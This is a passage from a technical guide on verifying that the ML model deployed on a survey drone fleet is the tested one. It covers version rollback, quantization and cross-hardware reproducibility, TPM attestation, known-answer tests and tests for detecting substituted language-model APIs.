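Raising the minimum version can block a legitimate rollback, even after a successful update. If the developer discovers three weeks later that version 8 overlooks cracks in rusty insulators, the drone cannot go back to version 7, although slot A still holds a complete copy. It has to wait for a newly signed manifest for version 7, which it can download only within reach of the ground station. An operator could wait for ten good flights before raising the minimum, but during those flights an attacker could still return the drone to version 7.

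MCUboot lets developers treat security flaws and ordinary faults differently. Each signed image can carry a security counter, separate from its version number, and the device rejects an image only if this counter is too low. The developer can raise the counter when an update repairs a security flaw and leave it unchanged when an update only improves accuracy, so that the device can still go back. For models, the developer should also raise it after withdrawing a version as dangerous, because otherwise the drone would still accept the withdrawn version 6. MCUboot can also compare ordinary version numbers, but only in overwrite mode, which leaves no old version to return to.

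### Groups that run different versions

The drones in a fleet rarely all change version at the same time. If each drone has a 90% chance of having installed version 8 after a week, a group of five has only a 59% chance of having it on every drone. Most published designs, including SateLight, cover updates to a single device, and Wei and colleagues leave coordinated updates across a network of AERO devices to future work.

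Suppose two drones photograph each insulator from opposite sides, and the ground station flags it if the average of their scores is at least 0.6. One drone runs version 7 and gives a cracked insulator 0.65. The other runs version 8, which has a lower threshold of 0.4, and gives it 0.45. Each drone alone would flag the insulator, but the average is 0.55, so the ground station does not flag it.

The drones may also misinterpret each other's messages. If one sends only a class number, the other may look it up in a different label list. The effect is the same as that of a mixed package, even though both drones have correct packages. Sending the class name avoids this. Some systems exchange a neural network's internal values instead of its results, and those values are generally not comparable between two training runs.

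If the link between drones can lose any message, no exchange of messages can guarantee that they all switch at the same moment, because the last message might be the one that gets lost. The group therefore has to cope with different versions for a while. Each message can include the version that produced it, so that the receiver applies the right threshold and label list, or ignores the message if it doesn't know that version. The developer can also release the change in two stages. The first update lets drones read both the old and the new messages. Once every drone has it, a second update makes them send the new ones. This can take months if some drones are in storage.

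The two slots offer a quicker solution. Before take-off, the drones compare what they have installed and choose the newest version that all of them hold. If four drones have versions 7 and 8 and the fifth has only version 7, they all fly with version 7. This fails if any of the four has already raised its minimum version to 8. The operator can avoid this by waiting to raise the minimum until the whole group has confirmed version 8, but then one drone in a shed keeps the old version acceptable on all the others. If version 8 repairs a security flaw, it is better to raise the minimum at once and fly without the fifth drone until it has been updated.

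## Whether the verified file is the model that runs

The drone has confirmed version 8, and the four files in slot B match the signed manifest. But the developer transformed the trained model to produce the model file, and the runtime transforms that file again when loading it, before the processor runs the model. Each transformation can change the model's answers, even without tampering.

### From the trained model to the chip

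Four steps lie between the model that the developer trained and the computation on the drone:

1. The developer trains the model in a framework such as PyTorch, and a converter rewrites it in the format of the drone's runtime.
2. Quantization, which is optional, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to eight would shrink the drone's model from 20 megabytes to about five.
3. A compiler chooses the instructions that the drone's chip will use. This may happen on the drone at the first start, and the runtime may save the result in a cache.
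4. The runtime loads the weights into memory and often rearranges them so that the chip can read them faster.

Every step produces new bytes and therefore a new hash. The PyTorch model, the file in slot B, the cache and the weights in memory can all have different hashes even when each is a correct copy of version 8. The manifest covers only the file in slot B, so the developer has to run the final tests on that file, not on the PyTorch model it came from.

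If the runtime finds a cache from version 7 and doesn't check which file it came from, the drone runs version 7 even though slot B holds the correct file. Keeping each version's cache in that version's slot prevents this.

Quantization changes the numbers in a model. In a simple scheme, the converter picks a scale s for each layer and stores each weight w as a code, the whole number nearest to w/s. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the codes from −127 to 127, s is about 0.0039. A weight of 0.1234 then becomes code 31, which the runtime reads as 0.1220. The values that pass from layer to layer need scales too. The converter usually chooses these by running calibration inputs through the model, so different calibration inputs give a slightly different model.

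In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) put four image classifiers and one text classifier through four converters and compared each converted model's first choice with the original's on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic matched the original's first choice on every input. The default settings of TensorRT, NVIDIA's converter, allow less precise multiplication and changed nine of one classifier's decisions.

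Eight-bit quantization changed far more. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two networks for small devices, lost between 2.6 and 84 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the converter. Any accuracy test would catch these losses. When ONNX Runtime converted ResNet50, accuracy fell by only 0.15 points, but the decision changed for 4.07% of the images, about 320. The quantized model corrected 102 of the original's errors and made 114 new ones. For the remaining hundred or so images, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

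Two builds of this model, made with the same recipe but different calibration images, disagreed on 3.44% of the test images. Rane ran the phone runtimes on desktop-type processors, so a real phone might behave differently. Rane also used each converter's documented recipe, and a careful developer might do better.

A converter can also produce a file that does not load. Rane encountered five converter faults, and in two of them the converter finished without an error but the runtime could not load the file. A developer who signs the file right after conversion would send such a file to the whole fleet.

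A program can also misread the scores of a converted model that returns them as eight-bit codes. Suppose the codes from −128 to 127 stand for scores from 0 to just under 1, in steps of 1/256. A program that treats the codes as scores and applies the drone's threshold of 0.6 will accept every code from 1 upwards. Code 1 stands for a score of 0.504, so the threshold drops from 0.6 to about 0.5 without any error message.

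### The same weights and recipe can give different files

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether quantizing the same weights twice gives the same file. They used GGUF, a file format for language models that people run on their own computers. Ten repeats on a single machine always gave byte-identical files. An Apple computer and a Linux computer running the same release of the same program produced different files for three of the four number formats tested.

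The cause is the way processors compute a × b + c. Some round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both in one operation and round once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01 if the processor rounds twice and 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088 if it rounds once.

The quantizer tries many scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales give nearly the same error, a rounding difference determines which one it keeps, and therefore which codes it stores. Other developers had already reported this cause and a compiler setting that disables the combined operation. With that setting, Liu and Tsai got identical files on both machines and no measurable loss of quality.

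Publishers rarely disclose enough for anyone else to repeat the process. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded the compiler, processor type and rounding setting, and only 19 named the release of the quantization program.

Liu and Tsai exactly rebuilt seven of eight files from one publisher on a Linux machine after supplying two missing details, the rounding setting and the number format of each tensor. They couldn't reproduce the publisher's calibration statistics, even with the same text and program release. None of the 186 entries matched, and using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

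For the drone, the simplest policy is to quantize the model once on one machine, then test and sign that file. If each drone quantized the model on board, different processors could produce different files, and the operator could not tell from the hashes whether a difference came from the processor or from tampering. Tolerating small differences is a weak substitute for an exact match. Liu and Tsai estimate that evenly scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected within the normal variation between machines. Their test completely missed a targeted change to the table that represents words.

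If a third party quantized the model, its signature on the file does not prove that the file came from the developer's weights.

### Exact copies that do not work

A model file can be built exactly to its recipe and still be useless. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested quantized language models from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running such models locally. The tests covered all 305 files in 15 model lines that could write code, stated their quantization level and were no larger than 8 gigabytes, plus 22 files from popular community repositories.

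Patodiya first tested each model on 15 easy programming tasks and flagged a file as suspect if it solved at most two of them while more precise versions of the same model solved at least eight. Patodiya then tested every suspect file on a full set of 164 tasks.

Seven of the 305 official files, or 2.3%, were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. They belonged to only three of the 35 models in the sample. All seven were among the 48 files that combined two- or three-bit quantization with a model of at most four billion weights, so 14.6% of that group failed. None of the seven crashed, and they produced text at normal speed. One answered a request for a one-line function with "program9 demon1 bil mess". An update check that tests only whether the model starts and responds would accept them.

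To find the cause, Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights. The rebuilt weights matched the published ones in every tensor, so none of the five files was damaged. The publisher had quantized them without calibration. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which accounted for four of the seven failures, adding calibration statistics raised the score from 0 to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four quantization levels. At the fourth, the model stayed weak with every calibration. The same uncalibrated recipe worked on the 1.5-billion-weight version, so a recipe that works on one size of a model may fail on another.

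The study's first version had attributed the failures to defective conversion because it compared the failing files with calibrated files from another distributor. Telling a damaged file from a bad recipe required a rebuild with the same recipe. Two community files failed for a third reason: they lacked the template that puts a question in the model's expected format. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 to 98 and from 18 to 101 of the 164 tasks.

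Patodiya proposes four checks before publication:

1. Measure how well the quantized model predicts ordinary text, and flag it if it does many times worse than the unquantized one.
2. Run the 15 tasks, which take about 30 seconds of computing on one consumer graphics card. Publish the file if it solves at least nine and the first check raised no flag.
3. Give the other files the full set of tasks, unless they fail almost completely, and publish those that solve at least 17.
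4. Rebuild any file that fails almost completely and try it with calibration. If that doesn't help, withhold it.

The 15 tasks seem to miss few complete failures. Patodiya tested 66 files that had passed, and none was completely broken. But most of them came from a group of 223, which could still contain as many as 22 broken files. The tasks cover only Python programming in one library, and they cannot detect a model that has become moderately worse. The drone's classifier is also a different kind of model, and eight-bit quantization is milder. But Rane's EfficientNet results show that a standard eight-bit recipe can ruin an image classifier too.

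### One file, different answers

Sending the same tested file to every drone avoids differences between builds, but the drones can still compute different results from it. The result of adding rounded numbers depends on the order in which they are added. Processors add several numbers at once, and a different processor or software library may group them differently. Whole numbers don't have this problem as long as the sum fits into the space reserved for it.

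Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, compared classifier outputs on four Raspberry Pi computers with three generations of processor. With the same type of software backend (the part of the runtime that does the arithmetic), a small 32-bit classifier gave identical outputs on all four. Changing only the backend on one of the computers altered the output for all 1,000 images, although the predicted labels stayed the same. The eight-bit version gave byte-identical outputs in all cases. Two larger eight-bit classifiers each gave identical outputs for 500 images on two of the computers.

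Eight-bit models therefore tend to vary when they are built, and 32-bit models when they run. The reproducibility that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found may not hold for eight-bit models on some older desktop processors, which cut off intermediate sums at 16 bits.

Identical labels in one experiment do not guarantee identical labels in another. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested the same model files for drone decisions on a Mac and on an RB3, a small development board. Overall scores were similar, but the two machines gave different answers to some questions. Rerunning 20 of these questions per model three times on each machine reproduced every disagreement, so chance did not explain them. The disagreements also remained when both machines received exactly the same encoded text.

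Rounding is only one cause. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared 87,840 models on several makes of accelerator chip, found that chips also treat exceptional values differently. One operation gave a single result on NVIDIA hardware but three different results over 10,000 runs on AMD hardware. For programs that locate objects in images, *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) traced most disagreements to the code that sorts detections and breaks ties, and to operations that a backend only partly supports.

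*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) shows how to search for such cases. The method makes small changes to a medical image that alter the deployed system's prediction but not the reference system's. It finds images on which the model's answer depends on the machine, whether or not either answer is correct.

The drone may not use the backend that the developer chose. In one experiment, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a faster backend, and the runtime accepted the request without an error but ran everything on its ordinary one. They recommend checking the records of the actual run, because the session's list of available backends does not show which one was used.

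### Recording the software around the model

An unchanged file can behave differently after a library update, so the drone needs a record of the software the developer tested the model with. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a small Python tool that creates such a record. When a developer saves a model, the tool writes a second file with the model's hash, the Python version, the system type and the versions of installed libraries that matter to the model. Before the model is loaded, the tool compares the hash and versions with those of the current file and software.

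Modelstamp ignores irrelevant changes, because otherwise every library update would cause an alarm. Dhekne tested this in 14 pairs of software environments. The tool reported changes in libraries such as NumPy and scikit-learn, and did not report changes in six unrelated packages. All 14 results were as expected, but Dhekne chose the cases to check that the tool follows its own rules, so they do not show how often it would catch a harmful change in practice. The experiments also didn't measure whether any of the library changes altered a model's predictions.

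In eight further tests, Modelstamp rejected four bad or suspicious packages and, by design, accepted four others. One of the accepted packages was an old but valid one that an attacker had resent. Modelstamp can authenticate its record with a secret key that the developer and the device share. For a fleet of drones, this is weaker than a signature, because a thief who extracts the key from one drone can create valid records for every drone that uses it.

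As it stands, Modelstamp would do little for the survey drone. The nine Python packages it tracks don't include PyTorch or LiteRT, and it doesn't record graphics drivers or hardware details. If a version differs, by default it prints a warning and loads the model anyway, and no one would see that warning during a flight.

The operator can list the runtime version, backend, chip and driver in the signed manifest and have the launcher compare that list with the drone's actual configuration at every start. If they differ, the drone can return to the previous runtime or stop using the classifier until the developer has tested the new combination. The check also catches an operating-system update that replaces the runtime months after the model arrived.

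### Changes after the check

Even with the right file and the right software, the model can change between the check and the computation. Suppose the launcher opens the model file by name, confirms its hash and closes the file, and the classifier then opens a file with the same name. If a synchronization program or an attacker has replaced the file in between, the classifier loads an unchecked model. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

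The remedy is to check the bytes that the classifier will use. The classifier reads the whole file into its own memory, hashes that copy, and gives the same copy to the runtime without reading the file again. This is easy for the drone's 20-megabyte file.

Large models make it harder to ensure that the verified file is the model that runs, because runtimes often map the file into memory instead of copying it. The operating system then reads each part only when the runtime uses it, and may discard a part and read it again later, so a change in storage can reach a model that is already running. Linux's fs-verity feature can detect such changes by keeping a Merkle tree for the file and checking each block whenever the system reads it from storage.

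If the model runs on a separate graphics processor, the weights are copied from main memory to that processor's own memory. Spoczynski and Melara note that someone with access to that memory or the connection could alter the weights after the main processor has checked them. They propose hashing the weights on the graphics processor itself. This shortens the gap between checking the weights and using them, but whoever controls the graphics processor could still falsify the result. They list hardware protection against this only as a future feature that depends on new Intel technology.

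A stored file can also be damaged without an attacker. Flash memory stores bits as electric charge, which leaks away over years, and faster if the chip is hot or worn. The storage controller keeps extra bits to repair small errors, but a drone left in a shed for several winters may accumulate more errors than the controller can repair. Hashing the file at every start detects the damage. The drone can then use the list of chunk hashes to find the bad chunk and download only that one.

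Bits in working memory can also flip because of radiation or a failing chip. An attacker's program on the same computer can sometimes cause flips by repeatedly reading nearby memory rows. The file in storage remains correct, so checking it again does not reveal the error.

The tests on the classifier ResNet18 showed that the damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Flipping the last bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.1234 changes it by less than a hundred-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 4 × 10^37.

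If each gigabyte of memory suffers one flipped bit a year, the drone's model, which takes up a fiftieth of a gigabyte, would have about one flip in 50 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 drones would have about 20 a year. The real rate may be very different because it depends on the chip and the altitude. Satellites face much more radiation because they are outside the atmosphere's protection.

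Error-correcting memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single wrong bit in the group and to detect any two. Many small, cheap boards don't have it. On those, the operator can restart the classifier before each flight to load a fresh copy from the verified file, which removes any bit flips from the previous flight.

A platform that can't restart often, such as a satellite, can hash the weights in memory at intervals. If the runtime has rearranged the weights, their hash won't match the one in the manifest. The satellite then has to load a verified file, hash the rearranged copy immediately and use that value as the reference for later checks. If it checks once an hour, a bit flip in the weights affects the results for half an hour on average before a check detects it. These checks don't detect flips in the program's code or in intermediate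 results, which can also produce wrong answers.

### Measured start-up

All of these checks run on the drone, and the operator sees only what the drone reports. An attacker who controls the drone's software can make it report "version 8, all checks passed" while it runs something else. Remote attestation lets another party check a signed report of what the drone has loaded. It relies on a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which many cheap boards lack.

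The chip contains registers that software cannot write to directly. At power-on, a register is set to a known value, usually zero. After that, software can only extend it with the hash of something, which is called a digest. The chip computes

new = H(old || digest),

where H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. The drone's start-up then runs as follows:

1. Code that nobody can change, built into the processor, hashes the bootloader, extends the register with the result and starts the bootloader.
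2. The bootloader does the same with the operating system.
3. The operating system does the same with the launcher, the classifier program and the runtime.
4. The classifier program hashes the model package as it loads it and extends the register once more.

The final value depends on every digest and on their order. An attacker who replaces the operating system cannot hide the change, because the bootloader measured the replacement before running it, and no later step can return the register to its earlier value. Finding other digests that lead to the expected value is as hard as breaking the hash function. The drone also keeps an ordinary log of all the digests, because the register's value alone isn't enough to identify which part has changed.

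Under measured start-up, a drone with a forged operating system still starts and flies, and someone can detect the forgery only by comparing the register with the expected value.

### The signed quote

To make that comparison from a distance, the ground station asks for a quote:

1. The ground station sends the drone a random number, the challenge.
2. The security chip signs the register's value together with the challenge, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
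3. The drone sends back this signed statement, the quote, along with its log.
4. The ground station checks the signature and the challenge. It then repeats all the extensions in the log and confirms that they lead to the signed value.
5. It compares each digest in the log with the expected one.

The challenge keeps the drone from sending an old quote from a time when its software was still genuine. RFC 9334, the general description of remote attestation that the IETF published in 2023, gives names to the parties involved:

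| Role in RFC 9334 | In the drone's case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The drone | Evidence about itself, here the quote and the log |
| Verifier | A program at the ground station | Judges the evidence |
| Relying party | The system that turns survey results into repair orders | Decides what to do with the verifier's judgement |
| Endorser | The maker of the security chip | Vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip |
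| Reference value provider | The developer | The expected digests |

The operator also has to write the rules for the verifier and the relying party. For example, the rules might accept version 7 as well as version 8 because part of the fleet has not yet updated.

Supplying the expected digests is the hard part in practice. If each drone compiles its own copy of the model and measures that, the verifier needs a separate digest for every combination of chip, driver and compiler version. As Liu and Tsai found with quantization, untampered builds can differ for reasons nobody has recorded. It is easier to measure the signed model file and the runtime, but then the attestation quote doesn't cover the compiled copy.

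### What a quote does not show

A correct quote shows which files the drone loaded but, like a signature, it doesn't guarantee that the model works well. A drone that loaded any of the seven broken files in the Ollama library would still produce a correct quote, because their bytes are exactly what the publisher released.

The quote also reflects only the state at the time of measurement. The register does not change if a bit flips in memory an hour after start-up, or if an attacker exploits a bug to take over the genuine classifier program while it runs. An attacker who takes over before the program loads the model can make it measure the real version 8 and then load another model.

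A careless design can give a false result without any attack. If the update program measured version 8 at installation, the quote would list version 8 even while the classifier still held version 7 in memory. The classifier program should therefore do the measuring when it loads the model.

An ordinary quote also contains no information about the results of a survey, so someone could attest a genuine drone and then submit results from another one. To link the results to the drone, the drone can include the hash of the survey file in the data that the chip signs. The quote then shows that a drone in a known state had this file. If only the measured classifier program can request such quotes, this is fairly good evidence that the program also produced the results.

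### A platform that reports once a week

A server in a data centre can answer a new challenge every minute, but the survey drone can answer one only when it reaches its ground station, once a week. The quote it returns then covers only the time since the drone last started. If the drone has restarted since Monday's flight, the register no longer holds any record of that flight.

The drone can close most of this gap by making and storing a quote at every start. The ground station gives it a challenge at each contact, which the drone uses for all its quotes until the next contact. Each quote then proves that the chip made it after the contact that supplied its challenge, but not on which day.

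A TPM also counts its restarts and includes the count in every quote. If the count was 41 last week and is 44 now, the ground station should have quotes for starts 42, 43 and 44. If the quote for 43 is missing, nobody can check what state the drone was in during that start, and the operator should treat any photos from that flight as unverified.

A quote takes up only about a kilobyte, although the log may be larger. Together they give the operator evidence only after the fact. If someone tampers with the drone at a random time in the week, the operator learns of it 3.5 days later on average. This is usually early enough to discard a classifier's results if they are waiting on the ground for a repair crew. If the model steers the drone, the evidence comes too late to protect the flights, so the drone itself has to refuse to start a model that fails its checks.

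### A proposal for the whole chain

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes linking all the stages of a model's life with signed records. The training data, trained weights, quantized file and deployed copy would each have a record containing the hash of the previous one. The quantization record would also list the hashes of the original and quantized weights, the hash of the quantization program and the error in each layer. The deployed model would sign every answer.

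The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which has no formal standing or endorsement. Its first version, dated 31 March 2026, was labelled a work in progress and expired on 2 October.

Its quantization record would also leave gaps that Liu and Tsai identified. The hash identifies the quantization program but isn't enough to build an equivalent one on another computer, and the record has no field for the calibration data. Limits on the error per layer would miss a small, targeted change.

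Sharif designed the proposal mainly for online services. A recipient would fetch the provider's keys from a web address and check that each answer has a recent timestamp, with a recommended window of 300 seconds. The drone delivers its results up to a week after computing them, so nearly all of them would fail this check.

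## Testing whether the installed model answers like the tested one

A correct attestation quote lists the files the drone loaded. But version 8 may still answer differently on the drone than it did in the developer's tests, for example because new camera software delivers the colours in a different order. To find such faults, the operator can run the installed classifier on photos from those tests and compare the answers.

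### The known-answer test

On the drone, a known-answer test works like this:

1. The developer picks photos from earlier surveys and runs them through the signed version 8 package on a test drone of the same type.
2. The developer records the four scores and the final result for each photo, and adds this record to the manifest.
3. After installing version 8, the drone runs the same photos through its own classifier, from the full-size photo to the final result.
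4. It compares its results with the record and returns to version 7 if they differ by more than the developer allows.

The recorded answers, like the final test results, have to be produced by running the signed file. If they came from the original PyTorch model, an eight-bit version with no faults could fail the comparison.

The photos can stay on the drone from one version to the next. At 2 megabytes each, 300 full-size photos would take 80 flights to download, so the operator copies them onto the drone once, in the workshop. After that, the test needs only new answers with each update. With four 4-byte scores per photo, the answers take up 4.8 kilobytes.

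### How many photos the test needs

Suppose a faulty copy gives a different result from the tested one on a fraction d of the photos that the drone meets. A single random photo misses the fault with probability 1 − d, and n random photos all miss it with probability

(1 − d)^n.

If the installed model answers differently from the tested one on a fraction d = 1% of photos, a test needs 299 photos for a 95% chance of detecting the difference. For small d, the number of photos needed is about n = 3/d.

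| Case | Share of photos with a different result | Random photos for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Invented small fault | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Old label list that swaps "cracked" and "missing" | 0.45% | 665 |
| Invented moderate fault | 1% | 299 |
| ResNet50 after Rane's eight-bit conversion | 4.07% | 73 |
| Invented large fault | 10% | 29 |

A copy that differs on 0.1% of photos would pass all 299 tests 74% of the time, so passing does not show that d is zero. The result also applies only to photos like those in the test. If the developer took them all from one power line in summer, the drone could pass and still fail on frosted insulators.

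Running the same photos again adds no information, because a copy that passed once will pass again. Giving each drone different photos helps if the whole fleet has the same fault. A hundred drones with 30 photos each cover 3,000 photos, enough to detect a shared fault that affects one photo in a thousand.

### Choosing better photos

According to the table, finding the old label list takes 665 random photos, but one photo of a cracked insulator is enough if version 8 classifies it correctly, because the old list changes the answer to "missing". The developer should therefore include at least one photo of each class. Similarly, a photo that scores 0.5 shows whether the drone uses the new threshold of 0.4 or the old one of 0.6.

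Comparing scores as well as labels makes every photo more informative. Version 7 and version 8 may give an intact insulator the same label, but they will hardly ever give it the same four scores. The drawback is that correct copies can also differ slightly in their scores.

Models that compute only with whole numbers can avoid that problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a check that runs a model on a fixed input, reports its largest difference from a floating-point reference, repeats the run to see whether the output is identical, and computes the output's SHA-256 hash. If outputs repeat exactly on every drone, the developer can replace the record with one 32-byte hash. But a mismatched hash doesn't show how large the difference was, so the drone should keep the scores when the test fails.

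*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) constructs inputs that react to small changes in the weights, for customers who upload a classifier to a cloud service and then see only its answers. If someone changes the weights W by a small amount Δw, each output changes by roughly its gradient with respect to W, multiplied by Δw, so inputs with a large gradient reveal small changes. The method starts from an ordinary image and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the outputs depend more strongly on the weights of the last layer, stopping before the image looks noticeably different.

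One such "sensitive sample" can miss a changed weight. Each weight in the last layer multiplies the output of a neuron in the layer before, so if that output is zero, changing the weight has no effect on the model's answer to that image. He and colleagues therefore started with the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly added the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In a face-recognition model, ten images together activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

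They tried this on a traffic-sign classifier they had retrained to misread stop signs but still recognise the other signs. Two sensitive samples revealed the change in 100% of trials, compared with 10.6% for two ordinary images. By the formula above, the 10.6% rate implies a d of about 5.5%, so 95% detection would take 54 ordinary images. Sensitive samples also revealed another classifier's conversion from 32 to eight bits, with 50% probability for one sample and over 99.9% for ten.

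He and colleagues state that their method gives no false alarms because a model's computation is deterministic. On the drones, this holds only if the hardware and the backend are the same as when the developer recorded the answers. If tiny changes in the weights alter the answer to an input, rounding differences may alter it too. *PublicCheck* (2022) has the same problem. It uses an image generator to alter an image until the predicted label is about to change. It needs only five queries, but two correct copies of a model are most likely to give different answers on images close to a decision boundary. Such inputs suit a fleet with identical boards or whole-number arithmetic.

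### What an attacker can do

A cloud provider that wants to hide a changed model can keep the original to answer any test inputs it recognises, and use the changed model for all other inputs.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary images with test images constructed by five methods, using 270 image classifiers modified by retraining, quantizing, pruning, flipping bits or adding hidden triggers. On average, the modified classifiers gave a different label from the original to 7.1% of ordinary images and to 49.4% of images from the most sensitive method. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed label would therefore need 41 ordinary images or five from that method. Because these figures are based on averages, detecting a milder modification would take more images of either kind.

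They then trained a program to spot the test images from the classifier's scores and internal values. The next table gives results for three of the five methods. MiSentry chooses images that a collection of modified models classifies differently from the original, while keeping the model's uncertainty within the normal range.

| Test images | Labels changed | Test images recognised | Queries for ten changed labels, with 95% probability |
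|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 1.2% (by mistake) | 221 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 99.8% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 98.1% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 96.1% | 2,589 |

Once the provider filters the tests, ordinary images work better than any of the specially constructed ones. This is partly unavoidable, because a provider can run both models on every query and treat any disagreement as a sign of a test. For the most sensitive method, this rule catches 49.4% of the tests and correctly lets through 92.9% of ordinary images, an average of 71.1%. Hoque and colleagues prove that the more often test images change labels compared with ordinary ones, the easier they are to tell apart. In practice, though, most of the recognition seems to come from traces left in the images when they are constructed.

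A provider that doesn't know the method does worse. In the worst case for the provider, PublicCheck needed only 66 queries. Hoque and colleagues also designed less conspicuous test images, but these changed their labels 7.19% of the time, almost the same rate as ordinary images.

A stored known-answer test is good at finding accidental faults but useless against an attacker who controls the drone's software. The 300 test photos and their correct answers are both in storage, so the attacker can install a forged classifier that recognises the photos and returns the recorded answers.

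The operator can do better by checking work that the drone has already done. After a survey, a technician copies the 10,000 photos and their labels by cable, runs the photos through version 8 on a trusted board of the same type, and compares the labels. At 50 milliseconds per photo, the run takes a little over eight minutes. The drone had to label the photos during the flight, when all of them were part of the real survey. To pass this check, the attacker would have to alter the photos too, or use the real version 8 throughout.

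A satellite can't send down everything, so its operator would check a random sample. Checking 299 of 10,000 images gives a 95% chance of detecting a change to 1% of the labels, but a change that affects only five chosen images has about an 86% chance of going undetected.

### Setting a tolerance

If the drone's model uses 32-bit arithmetic, a correct copy may fail an exact comparison of scores, because processors add rounded numbers in different orders. For example, with three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

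The tolerance could be based on theoretical limits on rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, each addition has a relative rounding error of at most about 6 × 10^−8, so a sum of 1,000 positive numbers can be off by about 6 × 10^−5 in the worst case. But errors usually cancel in part, and a typical error would be around 30 times smaller, so many real changes would fall within a worst-case tolerance. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for verifying neural-network computations, combines theoretical limits with measured errors and sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network, so that a disputed result can be traced to a single operation.

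For the drone, the developer can measure the differences directly. Suppose that many correct drones run the 300 test photos, and the developer notes the largest difference between any score and its recorded value. The median over the drones is 0.0002, and one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling or halving. The developer also damages a few hundred weights on purpose in other copies. Their median is 0.0032, with the same spread. In a fleet of 990 correct drones and 10 damaged ones, the tolerance then has these effects:

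| Tolerance | Correct drones that fail | Damaged copies that pass | False alarms in the fleet | Damaged drones found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 157 | 10 |
| 0.0008 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 23 | 9.8 |
| 0.0016 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 1 | 8.4 |

At a tolerance of 0.0008, the test flags correct drones at the same rate as it misses damaged ones. Because correct drones far outnumber damaged ones, about 70% of its alarms are false. Raising the tolerance to 0.0016 removes nearly all false alarms, but the test then misses one or two damaged drones.

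Repeating the test on the same drone is unlikely to help, since the same chip and software tend to produce the same rounding. Recording separate answers for each hardware revision is better because it narrows the spread. The operator can also keep the strict tolerance of 0.0004 and hash the model file after each alarm. If the hash matches and the runtime and backend are the tested ones, rounding probably caused the alarm.

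Labels need a tolerance as well. If version 8 scores a photo 0.3999 on one drone and 0.4001 on another, only the second drone flags the insulator. The developer can leave out photos whose recorded scores are within the tolerance of the threshold, unless the test is meant to detect such label changes.

A wide tolerance also gives an attacker room for small targeted changes, like the one that Liu and Tsai's test missed.

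### Comparing models that generate text

A model that writes text usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to calculated probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different texts, so comparing one answer with a recorded one proves little. Researchers have instead compared sets of answers. They developed the tests described here for cloud services, where a customer pays for one model and may receive a cheaper one.

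*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model to the same prompts. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the service match at 12 of 50 positions, two from the trusted copy also match at 12, and one from each source match at only 9. The distance between the two sources is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical models, it would be about zero. Shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance shows how often chance alone produces one this large.

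With 25 prompts and about ten 50-token answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A watermark is a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much less likely to detect a reduction in numerical precision from 32 to 16 bits. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. If all 31 had matched the original models, chance would have produced one or two flags. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which might be quantization, a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting.

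Quantization to eight bits has proved harder to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts to the service once and to a trusted copy of the model 100 times. They score each answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its words were. If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 trusted answers, its rank is 0.73. The 100 ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the models are identical and bunch up if they differ. A standard statistical test measures the bunching.

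Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that uses the quantized model for only a share of the requests. They plotted the detection rate against that share and used the area under the curve as a score from 0 to 1. Because they accept a 5% false-alarm rate, a test that cannot tell the two models apart can still score around 0.05.

| Model | Four-bit version | Eight-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 billion weights | 0.392 | 0.049 |
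| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 0.586 | 0.049 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 0.642 | 0.132 |

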